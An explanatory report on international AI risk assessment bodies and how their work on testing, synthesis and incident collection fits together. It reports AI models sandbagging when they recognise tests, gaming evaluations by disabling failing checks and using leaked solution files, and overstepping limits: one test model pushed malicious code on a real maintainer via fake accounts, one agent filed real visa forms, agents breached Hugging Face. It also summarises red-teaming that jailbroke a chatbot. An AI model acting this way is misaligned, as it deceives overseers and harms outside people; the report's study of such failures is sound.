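# The international bodies that assess AI risk, and how their work could fit together

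## What these assessments are and how they came to be several

An assessment of AI risk gives decision-makers an organised judgement of what researchers know and do not know about the harm AI can do. Governments have been planning and setting up international assessments since 2018. By December 2026 there were several, with no authority to divide the work among them.

An official who asks how dangerous AI is will get answers from at least five kinds of source. AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced AI (the most capable models) and study how to test it, can describe how particular models behaved. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose 38 members are mostly wealthy countries, collects reports of things going wrong with AI. The International AI Safety Report (the Safety Report), chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua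 Bengio, reviews the research on general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many kinds of task. The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel) has 40 experts and a wider brief. Groups of scientists also meet on their own initiative and publish what they agree on.

These answers don't line up well. Much of the mismatch comes from the kind of work behind each one.

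### Four kinds of work

Testing produces new facts about one system. An institute gets access to a model, sets it tasks and records what it does. Britain's institute, for example, has run models through simulated cyberattacks. The results become outdated when the model does, and their reliability depends on how much access the institute had and how good the test was. In its July 2026 preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) pointed out that government experts mostly see the test data that developers choose to share, and that some models may recognise a test and could deliberately underperform.

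Collecting data does not require access to a model. The OECD keeps a database of AI incidents, cases in which a system in use did harm or came close to it. The database misses incidents that nobody reports. For example, when people download an open model and run it on their own machines, its maker cannot see what they do with it.

A synthesis report reviews existing research and does no new experiments. The Safety Report is the clearest example, and more than 100 experts contributed to its second edition, Bengio's *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A synthesis can weigh many studies against one another, which no single test can do, but only once those studies exist. The evidence gap is the delay between a change in AI and solid research on its effects.

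The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between scientists from China and from Western countries, produce short joint statements. Such statements show who is prepared to sign them, but add no evidence.

One document can be both a synthesis and an agreed statement. At the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), scientists review the research, and representatives of 195 governments then approve the summary line by line (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024, *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI’s Risks*). Members of the UN Panel affirm only a broad consensus, and none of them has to endorse every point.

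For an official, the kind of assessment matters more than who published it. An official deciding whether a ministry may use a particular model next month needs test results, and a statement about AI in general will not help, even with a hundred signatures. A synthesis is more useful for drafting a law that should last ten years, which it would be unwise to base on one model's test scores.

### Credibility, relevance and legitimacy

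The usual tests of whether an assessment is any good come from research on environmental policy. In *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (2002), Cash, Clark and colleagues studied how science reaches decision-makers in fields such as fisheries, water management and El Niño forecasting. They concluded that information must be salient, credible and legitimate before anybody will act on it. *Knowledge systems for sustainable development*, a 2003 journal article, presented the same scheme.

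Credibility is whether the science seems plausible and technically adequate. Few officials can check this themselves, so they judge by who took part and whether the organisation has been right before. Relevance, which Cash and colleagues call salience, is whether the information bears on a choice the reader faces, at the right scale and early enough to affect that choice. Legitimacy is whether the people affected think the process was fair and took their concerns and circumstances into account.

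Each audience judges all three for itself, so the same report can satisfy one government but not another. A report also has to meet a minimum standard on each, and doing well on two does not make up for failing the third. The Global Biodiversity Assessment of the 1990s addressed questions that had little interest for the parties to the biodiversity treaty, and they largely ignored it. In its early years the IPCC had trouble with legitimacy, because participants from developing countries began to ask why so few of their scientists were involved.

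The evidence for the scheme consists of case studies. *Volcano alert level systems*, a paper on how scientists communicate volcanic danger, reports that the 2003 article drew on more than 30 of them. They covered subjects such as agriculture, fisheries and air pollution, so the scheme applies to AI by analogy. AI changes much faster than a fishery does, which probably makes it harder for an AI assessment to be timely enough to be relevant.

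Raising one attribute can lower another, as the negotiations over the UN Panel showed. Tony Oweke, who had represented the developing countries in UN talks on AI, describes the negotiations in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The bloc of developing countries wanted governments to have a channel for giving the Panel some guidance and a larger role in nominating its experts. That would have given more countries a reason to regard the results as partly theirs. The countries of the Global North fiercely opposed any opening for government influence, since readers discount science that politicians may have steered. Both sides had a point, and no wording of the resolution could have satisfied both completely.

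### From one panel to several bodies

The first plan was for a single body, and it came before most of the current ones existed. On 7 June 2018 the Canadian prime minister, Justin Trudeau, and the French president, Emmanuel Macron, announced that they wanted an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence. Under the mandate that the Prime Minister of Canada published, the panel would write reports and assessments at its members' request. It would also follow the work of the G7, the G20, the OECD and the UN, look for gaps and "maximise coordination".

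Its founders took the IPCC as their model, according to *The World Has a Plan to Rein in AI* (Simonite, 2020), but the resemblance was loose. In the IPCC, governments help set the questions and approve the summaries. The draft structure in the Government of Canada's *International Panel on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) put industry and civil society on a steering committee with states and scientists. It also included working groups, an independent secretariat and a yearly plenary of experts.

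The United States at first refused to join. The Next Web's *US joins G7 AI alliance to counter China’s influence* (2020) reports that White House officials feared the group would hurt American technology firms, although it had no regulatory power. The other six G7 countries supported the project by January 2020, according to Simonite's *The World Has a Plan to Rein in AI* in WIRED. By then the founders had renamed it the Global Partnership on AI. Macron had presented it in October 2019, which is presumably why the OECD (2024) dates its announcement to that year rather than 2018. The United States joined in May 2020 to contain China's influence. The Partnership started work that year with fifteen founding members; the list in the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance* includes India, Mexico and Singapore, but not China.

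The OECD hosted the secretariat of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence from the beginning. Two centres of expertise supported the working groups. According to a copy of the launch statement, FCC Singapore's *Launch of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence by 15 Founding Members*, the centre in Paris, under the French computing institute Inria, covered the future of work and the commercial use of AI, and the centre in Montreal covered the other topics. A third centre, in Tokyo, came later.

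The Partnership grew to 28 countries and the European Union and did research on a range of AI questions, but it never became an IPCC for AI. Its mandate is a better explanation than The Next Web's verdict that it had made little impact, which dates from May 2020, before the work had properly begun. The founders wanted to guide "responsible adoption" and economic growth, and risk was one theme among many. After ChatGPT came out in late 2022, governments worried about the most capable models in particular, and according to Pouget and colleagues, that concern gave momentum to a new, dedicated effort. In July 2024 the Partnership merged with the OECD's own AI work, in an arrangement covering 44 countries.

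The new effort was the Safety Report, which the UK government commissioned in November 2023 at the AI Safety Summit in Bletchley Park, with the support of 28 countries and the EU. Its mandate was for one year, but it continued beyond that. An interim version went to the Seoul summit in May 2024. The first full edition followed in January 2025, according to the UK government's *International scientific report on the safety of advanced AI*, and the second on 3 February 2026, the date on PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026).

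Meanwhile, governments had been founding AI safety institutes, and in November 2024 a group of them launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network).

The UN Panel has a separate origin. An advisory body that the Secretary-General convened in 2023 proposed a scientific panel, and member states included the idea in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024. The General Assembly then created the Panel by consensus in resolution 79/325 of 26 August 2025, according to the UN's *FAQ* on the Panel. The same resolution established the Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the Global Dialogue), a UN meeting of governments and others at which the Panel presents its reports. The Panel can also issue thematic briefs between its annual reports. It announced the first in September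 2026 under the heading *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026).

Governments never closed an older body to make room for a newer one, though they came closest when the Partnership merged with the OECD. The table shows the situation in December 2026.

| Body | Dates | Who runs it | What it produces | How often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global Partnership on AI | Announced 2018; began 2020; joined the OECD July 2024 | Member countries, with the OECD | Expert research on AI policy | No fixed cycle |
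| OECD | AI policy work since 2016; Recommendation on AI 2019, updated 2024 | 38 member governments, by consensus | Incident database, company reports, policy analysis | Continuously |
| International Dialogues on AI Safety (one of several scientists' groups) | First meeting October 2023 | The scientists and their host organisations | Short joint statements | After meetings |
| Safety Report | Commissioned at Bletchley, November 2023; full editions January 2025 and February 2026 | Bengio and independent experts; the UK government as host | Synthesis of research on general-purpose AI | About once a year |
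| The Network | Launched November 2024; renamed December 2025 | The member institutes, each under its own government | Testing methods and joint tests | No fixed cycle |
| UN Panel | Resolution 79/325, August 2025; members took office February 2026; first report July 2026 | 40 experts serving in a personal capacity | Synthesis on opportunities, risks and impacts; thematic briefs | Report yearly, briefs as needed |

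The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI will submit its next annual report to the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, according to the web page for its *Preliminary Report*. Reuters, in The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*, described the next report as more comprehensive than the first.

### What fragmentation means

People who look at a table like this tend to call the field fragmented. The UN Panel's preliminary report uses that word for laws, where countries have adopted conflicting rules. Applied to assessments, it means that several bodies do related work without agreeing how to divide it, which can lead to duplication, contradiction and gaps.

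The Safety Report and the UN Panel are the obvious candidates for duplication, because both review existing research. Bengio chairs the first and co-chairs the second. The UN says in its FAQ that the Panel fills a gap "that no existing body currently addresses", and contrasts the Panel's continuing work with one-off reports. But the Safety Report is not a one-off, since two full editions of it had come out before the Panel published anything. The breadth of the Panel's mandate and membership is a better argument that it fills a gap.

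Doing the work twice is not always a waste, because a second team can catch the first team's mistakes if it goes back to the evidence. If it cites the first team instead, it provides no such check. The Panel, citing the Safety Report, warns that policymakers face an "evidence dilemma": they must either act before the science is firm or wait until it may be too late. An official who finds this warning in both documents should not count it as two independent findings.

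Two bodies contradict each other when they give incompatible answers to the same question. Many apparent contradictions turn out to involve two different questions. The Panel cites an American study in which employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI fell by roughly 15% in relative terms, and Danish data that show almost no effect on jobs, hours or wages. It treats the difference as evidence that institutions shape the outcome. If one body had reported only the American figure and another only the Danish data, they would have appeared to contradict each other. Real disagreement can also occur within a single body. Ireland's representative on the Safety Report's advisory panel dissented from the interim version because its general tone seemed "excessively negative".

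When one assessor's remit excludes a question, a second assessor with a different remit can take it up. The General Assembly confined the UN Panel to non-military matters, so the Panel leaves out autonomous weapons and the military aspects of chemical and biological misuse. The interim Safety Report covered only general-purpose systems, which excluded facial recognition and the algorithms that recommend posts and videos. But a wide mandate doesn't ensure that such gaps are filled. The UN Panel may study any civilian use of AI, yet its first report is also mainly about general-purpose systems.

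So the number of bodies does not determine whether any of the three problems occurs, and merging them all into one organisation would not remove the causes. The UN is a single organisation, yet Oweke describes entities within it that have overlapping AI mandates, fight over responsibilities and lobby governments against one another as donor funding shrinks.

There are also reasons to want more than one assessor. Pouget and colleagues argue that no single process can meet all the demands on it, because including every country slows the work, covering every topic makes it less coherent, and accepting only peer-reviewed research excludes the newest information, much of which is held inside companies. They therefore propose two complementary reports. Their argument supports having several bodies that have agreed who does what, but the bodies in the table have no such agreement. Whether they duplicate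 or contradict each other's work, or leave gaps, depends on what each of them does.

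## Testing AI systems: the government institutes and their network

The government institutes are the only bodies in the table that regularly run experiments on the models themselves. One of the largest is Britain's AI Security Institute (called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025), which also provides the secretariat for the Safety Report. Its tests of whether AI can break into computer networks show how such experiments work.

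### How an institute tests a model

The institute first needs access to the model. Anyone can use a released chatbot, but developers add safeguards to stop it from helping with harmful requests. A tester who wants to know what the model could do without them needs a special version. Only the developer can provide one if the model is closed, meaning that its underlying files are private. If the model is open-weight, the tester can download the files without permission. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the AI Security Institute, describes the institute's network tests of OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards switched off.

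It is less clear how much else the companies share. The institute advertises "privileged access to their development approaches", but The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that its researchers get no information about how companies train their top models. Access may differ between companies, but a British test result may not reflect an inspection of how the model was made.

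The institute mainly studies cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and the manipulation of people. It also studies whether models notice that they are being tested. For each subject, it needs a task hard enough to distinguish between models. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview, from the American developer Anthropic, became the first model to complete The Last Ones, the institute's simulated attack on a small and weakly defended company network. The institute then built harder simulations in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls, and its designers planted no way in, so a model can succeed only by finding weaknesses they did not intend.

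The tester then runs the task several times. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into Zero Energy in all 12 attempts without human help, and the quickest took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. Astra's true success rate could still be below 100%. If the runs were independent, a model that succeeds 78% of the time would succeed in all 12 about one time in twenty. The conditions also favoured the attacker, because no security team was watching the simulation and a set-up error gave the model a head start.

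Testers assess safeguards differently, by trying to defeat them. Reporters from The New York Times watched four of the institute's experts ask a chatbot for instructions to make anthrax. When it refused, the experts used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts until it gave a recipe. The same team took about six hours to get hacking advice from what was then OpenAI's newest chatbot. The results of such attacks, called red-teaming, depend heavily on the attackers' skill and patience.

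MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the institute warned that low-budget tests may understate what models can do in cyberattacks, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive". Testing can also be dangerous. That same month the institute discovered that models in its cybersecurity tests had acted against real people outside the test. In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) says the attempt caused no real-world harm. The institute has since tightened the isolation and monitoring of its tests.

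Finally, the institute reports the problems it found to the developer, which tries to fix them. Companies then report back, the head of the red team, Xander Davies, told The New York Times. The institute also publishes blog posts and technical papers, sometimes very quickly. Its findings on Mythos came out six days after Anthropic announced the model. But it keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain government agencies and companies. There are good reasons to withhold dangerous details, such as a recipe for anthrax, but the public sees only the results the institute chooses to publish.

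### Four testers with different powers

Other governments' testing bodies differ from the British one mainly in funding and legal authority. The table compares the British institute with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the European Union's AI Office and the Canadian AI Safety Institute, one of the smaller bodies.

| Tester | Staff and money | Legal powers | Access to models |
|---|---|---|---|
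| UK AI Security Institute | More than 100 technical staff; £66 million a year | None over developers | Voluntary, often before release |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | About $10 million in 2026 | None over developers | Voluntary agreements with five companies |
| EU AI Office | More than 125 staff in 2025, most of them not testers; advice from a scientific panel of up to 60 | Can demand information and access, and the Commission can impose fines | By law, for models on the EU market |
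| Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$50 million over five years | None over developers | Voluntary; open-weight models need no permission |

At the exchange rate The New York Times used, the British institute has nearly nine times the budget of the American centre. The American budget is closer to Canada's, although the United States is home to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement agency. Since June 2025, its task has been to write security guidelines and help industry develop voluntary standards.

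The American centre has agreements with the most important AI companies. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the centre announced agreements on pre-release testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, and had signed others with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024. An executive order of 2 June 2026 made the centre's place in the American system less certain. The order invited developers to give the federal government up to 30 days of access before release, but it put the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA in charge and left NIST only a consultative role. Tanner and colleagues note that the order does not directly mention testing, and that it is unclear whether the centre's evaluators will get this access.

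The EU chose to make cooperation a legal duty. Its AI Act of 2024 lets the AI Office, part of the European Commission, require documents from the maker of a general-purpose model. If these are not enough, or if the Office suspects a large-scale risk, it can evaluate the model itself and demand access, including to source code. A company that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could enforce these rules.

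The Office's scientific panel consists of independent experts who advise on enforcement. Its strongest instrument is a "qualified alert", a formal warning to the Office that a particular model may pose a concrete risk across the EU. An alert can lead to an evaluation of the model. Despite the similar name, the panel differs from the UN Panel in that it advises a regulator on individual models rather than reviewing the whole field every year.

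The British institute has the technical experience but must ask for access. The AI Office can insist on access, but its staff have to cover legal and policy work as well as technical work. The EU's power is also limited to models on the EU market, so it is of little use when a developer releases a model only to American organisations, as Anthropic did in September 2026.

### The Network and its joint tests

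Part of the case for the Network was that no institute can test everything, and that a company operating in many countries would rather not face a different test in each. The American centre, then called the US AI Safety Institute, launched the Network in November 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China and India have similar institutes but are not members.

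The members began by testing models together. In the first exercise, in November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B. They measured its academic knowledge, its performance in several languages, and how often it made things up when asked to answer from a supplied text. They wanted to learn how institutes with different practices could run the same test.

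Singapore led the next exercise, which began in February 2025 and tested whether safeguards work equally well in different languages. The testers put more than 6,000 newly translated prompts to two open-weight models in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, other crime, intellectual property and attempts to get around the safeguards. Both people and a language model graded the answers. The strength of the safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm, and so did the reliability of the automated grader. A country whose people speak Telugu or Kiswahili therefore cannot rely on a safety score from an English test, or on a fully automated repeat of that test in translation. The Network's report on the exercise lists participants from every member except the United States.

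A third exercise, in 2025, tested agents, which are AI systems that use tools such as a web browser to carry out tasks by themselves. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on cybersecurity. The participants were more interested in problems with the tests than in the scores, because methods for testing agents were still new. An outside reader can learn a good deal from the exercises about how to test models, but rather little about which models are dangerous.

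The Network made that emphasis official at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, when it dropped "safety institutes" from its name and committed itself to the science of measurement, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Britain became Network Coordinator, a role that in 2026 involved leading the work to turn the discussions into detailed guidance. The role gives Britain no authority over the other institutes, each of which answers to its own government.

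Those governments want different things from the Network. The British minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, described its mission as building trust in AI. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says the American centre takes part to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". Members with different aims can still agree on how to calculate a margin of error, and the narrower focus probably helped to keep the United States in. Because of that focus, however, the Network offers no joint opinion on how dangerous AI is, and anyone who wants it to host a wider assessment would have to add that function.

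### What the members agreed and left open

The discussions in San Diego led to a short document in February 2026, the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. The members agreed that testers should decide before they start what they want to find out, and explain their methods so that others can repeat the work. Testers should check their results, for instance by reading transcripts, and describe each evaluation separately, with headline findings that a non-specialist can follow. They should decide whether to measure a model's best performance or its performance in ordinary use, and set the model up accordingly. They should also state their uncertainty, make the test conditions realistic, and consider other languages and cultures.

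Few testers would object to any of this, and NIST itself calls the consensus preliminary. The five open questions include the harder matters. Members had not settled whether a test should always start from a risk model, meaning an account of how what the test measures could lead to real-world harm. They also had not settled what to put first when money and time run short, how much to publish about dangerous capabilities, or how strict a template for reports should be. They agreed that evaluators should test whole AI systems, with their tools and safeguards, as well as the models inside them, but not on how to do it.

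For anyone combining results from several countries, these gaps matter more than the agreement. Two institutes could follow all the agreed principles and still publish reports that nobody can compare if one started from a terrorist attack scenario, the other started from a public test for chatbots, and each left out different details.

The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes how individual members had taken up three of the questions by the time the Network met in Seoul in July. Canada's institute argued for as much openness as possible, except for details such as data on weapons or methods of breaking safeguards. The French institute advised testers with few resources to ask first which decision the work will inform and which results would change it, and to start with light tests that show whether deeper ones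 are worthwhile. Singapore's institute wrote about testing whole systems in realistic settings. The other members have not adopted these positions.

### The July 2026 guidance on automated tests

The joint product of the Seoul meeting was *Best Practice*, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's guide to automated evaluations. In these evaluations, software, often another language model, grades the answers. The guide is for third-party evaluators, who are neither the developer nor the user, and covers tests that somebody else has already designed.

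A tester who follows it begins by writing down the purpose of the test and defining the ability to be measured, for example answering science questions at graduate level. The tester then looks for an existing benchmark, a standard set of tasks, that measures this ability. Some benchmarks are useless because all the best models score close to the maximum. Others have leaked into training data, so a high score may reflect memorization. The tester should read some of the questions and look for a meaningful comparison, such as how well people do.

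Next, evaluators try to get the model to perform at the level the test is supposed to measure, which they call elicitation. They rewrite instructions, change settings and try again. As in other sciences, if they keep adjusting until the score looks good and then report that score, it partly reflects how long they kept trying. The guide therefore divides the questions into separate sets. The tester looks closely at two to five questions, uses 70–80% for adjustments, and keeps the remaining 20–30% unseen until the final run.

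Dividing the questions makes the final score less precise. If a benchmark has 100 questions, the final score may rest on about 25 of them. For a model that gets half of those right, the standard error is then √(0.5 × 0.5 / 25), or ten percentage points, so a ten-point lead over another model could easily be chance. The guide says that the percentages are only a rule of thumb and that the absolute number of questions is what usually matters.

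During the run, the tester repeats each question and records everything that could affect the score: the version of the model, the company that served it, the settings, how much reasoning the model was allowed to do, and whether safeguards were on. The number of attempts is particularly important. Under a rule called pass@k, a model passes a question if any one of k attempts succeeds. A model with a 10% chance per attempt passes 10% of the time with one attempt, but about 65% of the time with ten independent attempts. Both figures are correct, but a reader who sees only one may get the wrong impression.

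After a test, people should check for errors by grading a sample of the answers and comparing their grades with the automated grader's. The tester should also read transcripts for signs of cheating, since models have looked up answers online, disabled checks they were failing and used solution files left in the test environment. A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. The tester should report any transcript in which the model mentions this, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and nobody can yet measure that reliably.

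This is sound advice, and much of it would improve any field that relies on tests. But the guide leaves out red-teaming, tests of agents, studies of whether AI makes people more capable of doing harm, and tests of how a model tends to behave when left to itself. These methods produced the institutes' most alarming findings. The anthrax test was red-teaming and Zero Energy was a test of agents, so the members have so far standardised the easier part of their work. They plan to turn to agents next.

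### Washington's request to withhold models

The British institute's access to American models had always depended on the companies, and in 2026 it turned out to depend on the US government too.

In April the institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive Mythos for safety testing. By the summer, American officials were much more involved in decisions about access to models. In June the Commerce Department placed two Anthropic models under export controls, and the White House rejected a British request for an exemption, according to a timeline in *Britain's AI testers return as calls for oversight widen* (Linford, 2026). *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in July the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

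In early September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the institute. Kelly (2026) reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that it was the first Anthropic model released without first being tested by the institute. On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the institute would not get these either.

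Politico reported the reason on 24 September. The White House had asked both companies to keep new models from the British testers until a US review. Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) repeated the report the next day and described Politico's sources as a person familiar with the matter and a senior US official. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026). The stated aim was to secure American systems before partners received the models, which is a reasonable concern given what Mythos could do to a computer network. The US official also told Politico that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". If so, the policy caused little delay in April, when the institute published its findings on Mythos within a week.

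On 11 October, 17 days after the request became public, the Telegraph reported that the administration had withdrawn it and that American developers could again share models with the institute before release. Reuters relayed the report in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), published in The Straits Times. Representatives of President Trump and the two companies did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions.

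The evidence for both the request and the withdrawal is good but not official. Reuters did not independently confirm either. The request has some further support: a British official told Bloomberg that Politico's account of it was correct, and the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute had no access to Anthropic's model. The evidence for the withdrawal is the Telegraph's report, followed by the institute's publication on 1 December of its results for GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI had released that model in mid-November, and a version without cyber safeguards could only have come from OpenAI.

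Voluntary access has given a foreign government an early look at some of the most capable models in the world, although no law required companies to provide it. Its weakness is that it can stop without a public decision, a stated reason or any way to appeal. Neither company had to obey an informal request, but Anthropic appears to have complied, and it had reason to after facing export controls in June. The request also came at an awkward time, with three models launched in a single week. Researchers can still learn what a model can do from a test done a month later, but the developer cannot use the results to fix problems before release.

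An international assessment that relied on one institute's early access would have had a gap in its evidence that September. Joint testing does not remove this risk, because most members depend on the same few American companies for access. Open-weight models offer a partial substitute. The AI Security Institute found that two recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, perform about as well in cyber tests as closed models released four to seven months before them. Testers without any access to closed models can therefore study roughly what the leading models could do half a year ago, which is a long time in this field.

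### What a test can add to an international assessment

That comparison is also an example of what institutes do best. Through most of 2025 the same measurement had found a gap of six to ten months, so open models were catching up. A synthesis report cannot produce such a series from the literature, because someone has to run similar tests on successive models. The institutes can also run tests quickly. In the cyber tests, models went from completing an attack on a weakly defended network in April to breaking into a much better defended one by December, and the evidence was public within weeks of the latest model's release.

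A model's success on a test is stronger evidence than its failure. If a model breaks into Zero Energy, it is clearly capable of doing so under those conditions. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or the tester may have given it poor instructions or too small a budget, or it may have recognised the test and held back. Assessors can therefore safely report that a model is able to do something dangerous, but should be much more cautious about reporting that it is not, particularly if only one institute has tried.

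To estimate the risk from a model's capability, an assessor also needs to know how many people would want to misuse the model, whether the public version would refuse them, how good the defenders are, and how much damage would follow. No institute's test provides this information, and the Network's guide expressly leaves the interpretation of results to others. Tests on a single model mostly can't measure harms that build up across a whole society, such as the loss of jobs, so an assessment that relied too heavily on the institutes would give these harms too little space.

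When an assessment does use a test result, it has to state the test conditions too. A minister can use the finding that "GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a simulated network in 12 of 12 attempts, with its safeguards off and no defenders present". After two or three people have shortened it, it becomes "AI can hack a company for $50", which leaves out all of those conditions.

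## Collecting incidents, indicators and company reports: the OECD

Laboratory tests can establish what a model can do, but not how often AI harms people in use. The OECD collects evidence on that question. It maintains definitions that governments have agreed on and three collections of data meant to continue from year to year: news reports of incidents, ratings of what AI can do, and companies' accounts of their own practices. It has no testing programme like Britain's and does not review all the research.

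### Incident, hazard and serious incident

Before anyone can count AI incidents, they have to decide what an incident is. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, drew on more than 30 existing frameworks and built the OECD's terms on the difference between harm that has happened and harm that could happen. An AI incident is an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to at least one of these harms:

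- injury or damage to health, including mental health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident, so a near miss is a hazard. A serious incident involves death or a similarly grave form of the listed harms. A disaster is a serious incident that may leave a community unable to cope using only its own resources.

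*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. In May and August 2026, it filed 20 incomplete visa applications. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised.

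Under the OECD's definitions this was probably a hazard, because nobody seems to have suffered any harm. If one form had carried a real traveller's details, and officials had processed it and wrongly turned the traveller away, that would have been an incident, if only because the OECD counts financial loss as harm to property. If thousands of forms had put the visa system out of action for a week, that would also have been an incident, since government operations can count as critical infrastructure. But a disruption of infrastructure is a serious incident only if it is both serious and irreversible, so a week's failure followed by a full recovery would not qualify on that ground. It could still qualify if it caused serious harm to property or communities.

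Perset and Aranda leave each jurisdiction to decide what "serious" means, and the answers already differ. Two governments can therefore use the OECD's terms and still count different numbers of serious incidents. In 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, Californian officials said the breach did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, while OpenAI did notify the EU authorities. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch 2026) argues that EU law required a report in this case but may not in future ones.

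### How an event enters the monitor

The OECD applies its definitions in the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, a public database compiled automatically from news articles. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the process. A news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same occurrence into "events". The monitor selects events with AI-related tags, about 1,000 a day. A small language model, GPT-4o mini, discards those that seem irrelevant. A larger model, GPT-4o, then uses a summary of each remaining event to classify it as an incident, a hazard or unrelated.

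The models then classify the individual articles in the same way, and the event takes the most common label. If an event was first labelled an incident but two of its three articles are classified as reports of a hazard, the monitor relabels it as a hazard. Another model, o3-mini, uses three articles from highly ranked outlets to write a title and summary and fill in details such as the country, the type of harm and the severity. Finally, the software finds the ten most similar entries in the database, and the model checks whether the new event belongs with any of them.

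This method is cheap and fast, and it covers far more news than human editors could read, but the label depends partly on how journalists framed the story. An event that hurt somebody could be labelled a hazard if most coverage focused on what might happen next. The monitor collects articles on an event for only four days, and the OECD acknowledges that later articles are likely to be recorded as separate events. News of a lawsuit filed months after a death could therefore create a second entry for the same death.

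The OECD does not independently verify the entries in its monitor, whereas people review each submission to the AI Incident Database, an independent collection with a similar scope. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) drew 7,027 entries from the OECD's monitor and 1,200 from the AI Incident Database. Much of that gap presumably comes from how each one collects entries.

Some entries describe trends or plans rather than single events. OECD's *Dramatic Surge in Deepfake AI Harms in 2025* (2025) is a single entry for a news story about a year's growth in fake videos and voices. Another entry concerns Finland's plan to use AI throughout its public sector, which raised worries about jobs. The plan can count as a hazard because the definition covers risks that could lead to an incident. In 2026 the OECD put the total at about 16,133 incidents and hazards, a figure that counts a government plan,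 a year of deepfakes and an individual death equally.

### What press-based counts miss

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) lists six conditions an event must meet before it enters a database like this one. The harm must be detectable, somebody must recognise that AI was involved, a record must exist, the record must reach somebody who reports it, the database must pick up the report, and the event must fit the database's definition.

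Small differences at each filter compound. Suppose one kind of harm has a 90% chance of passing each of the six filters, and another has a 50% chance. About 53% of the first kind would reach the database, but less than 2% of the second. A chatbot incident that shocks an American user and goes viral is likely to get through. Mengesha and colleagues contrast it with a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English. Nobody there may ever notice the pattern or write an article about it.

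*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, found that the OECD's monitor and two other databases rely mainly on English-language sources and undercount harms that build up slowly, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. Institutes' tests are also poor at detecting slow harms, so an international assessment that combines incident data with test results could still miss them.

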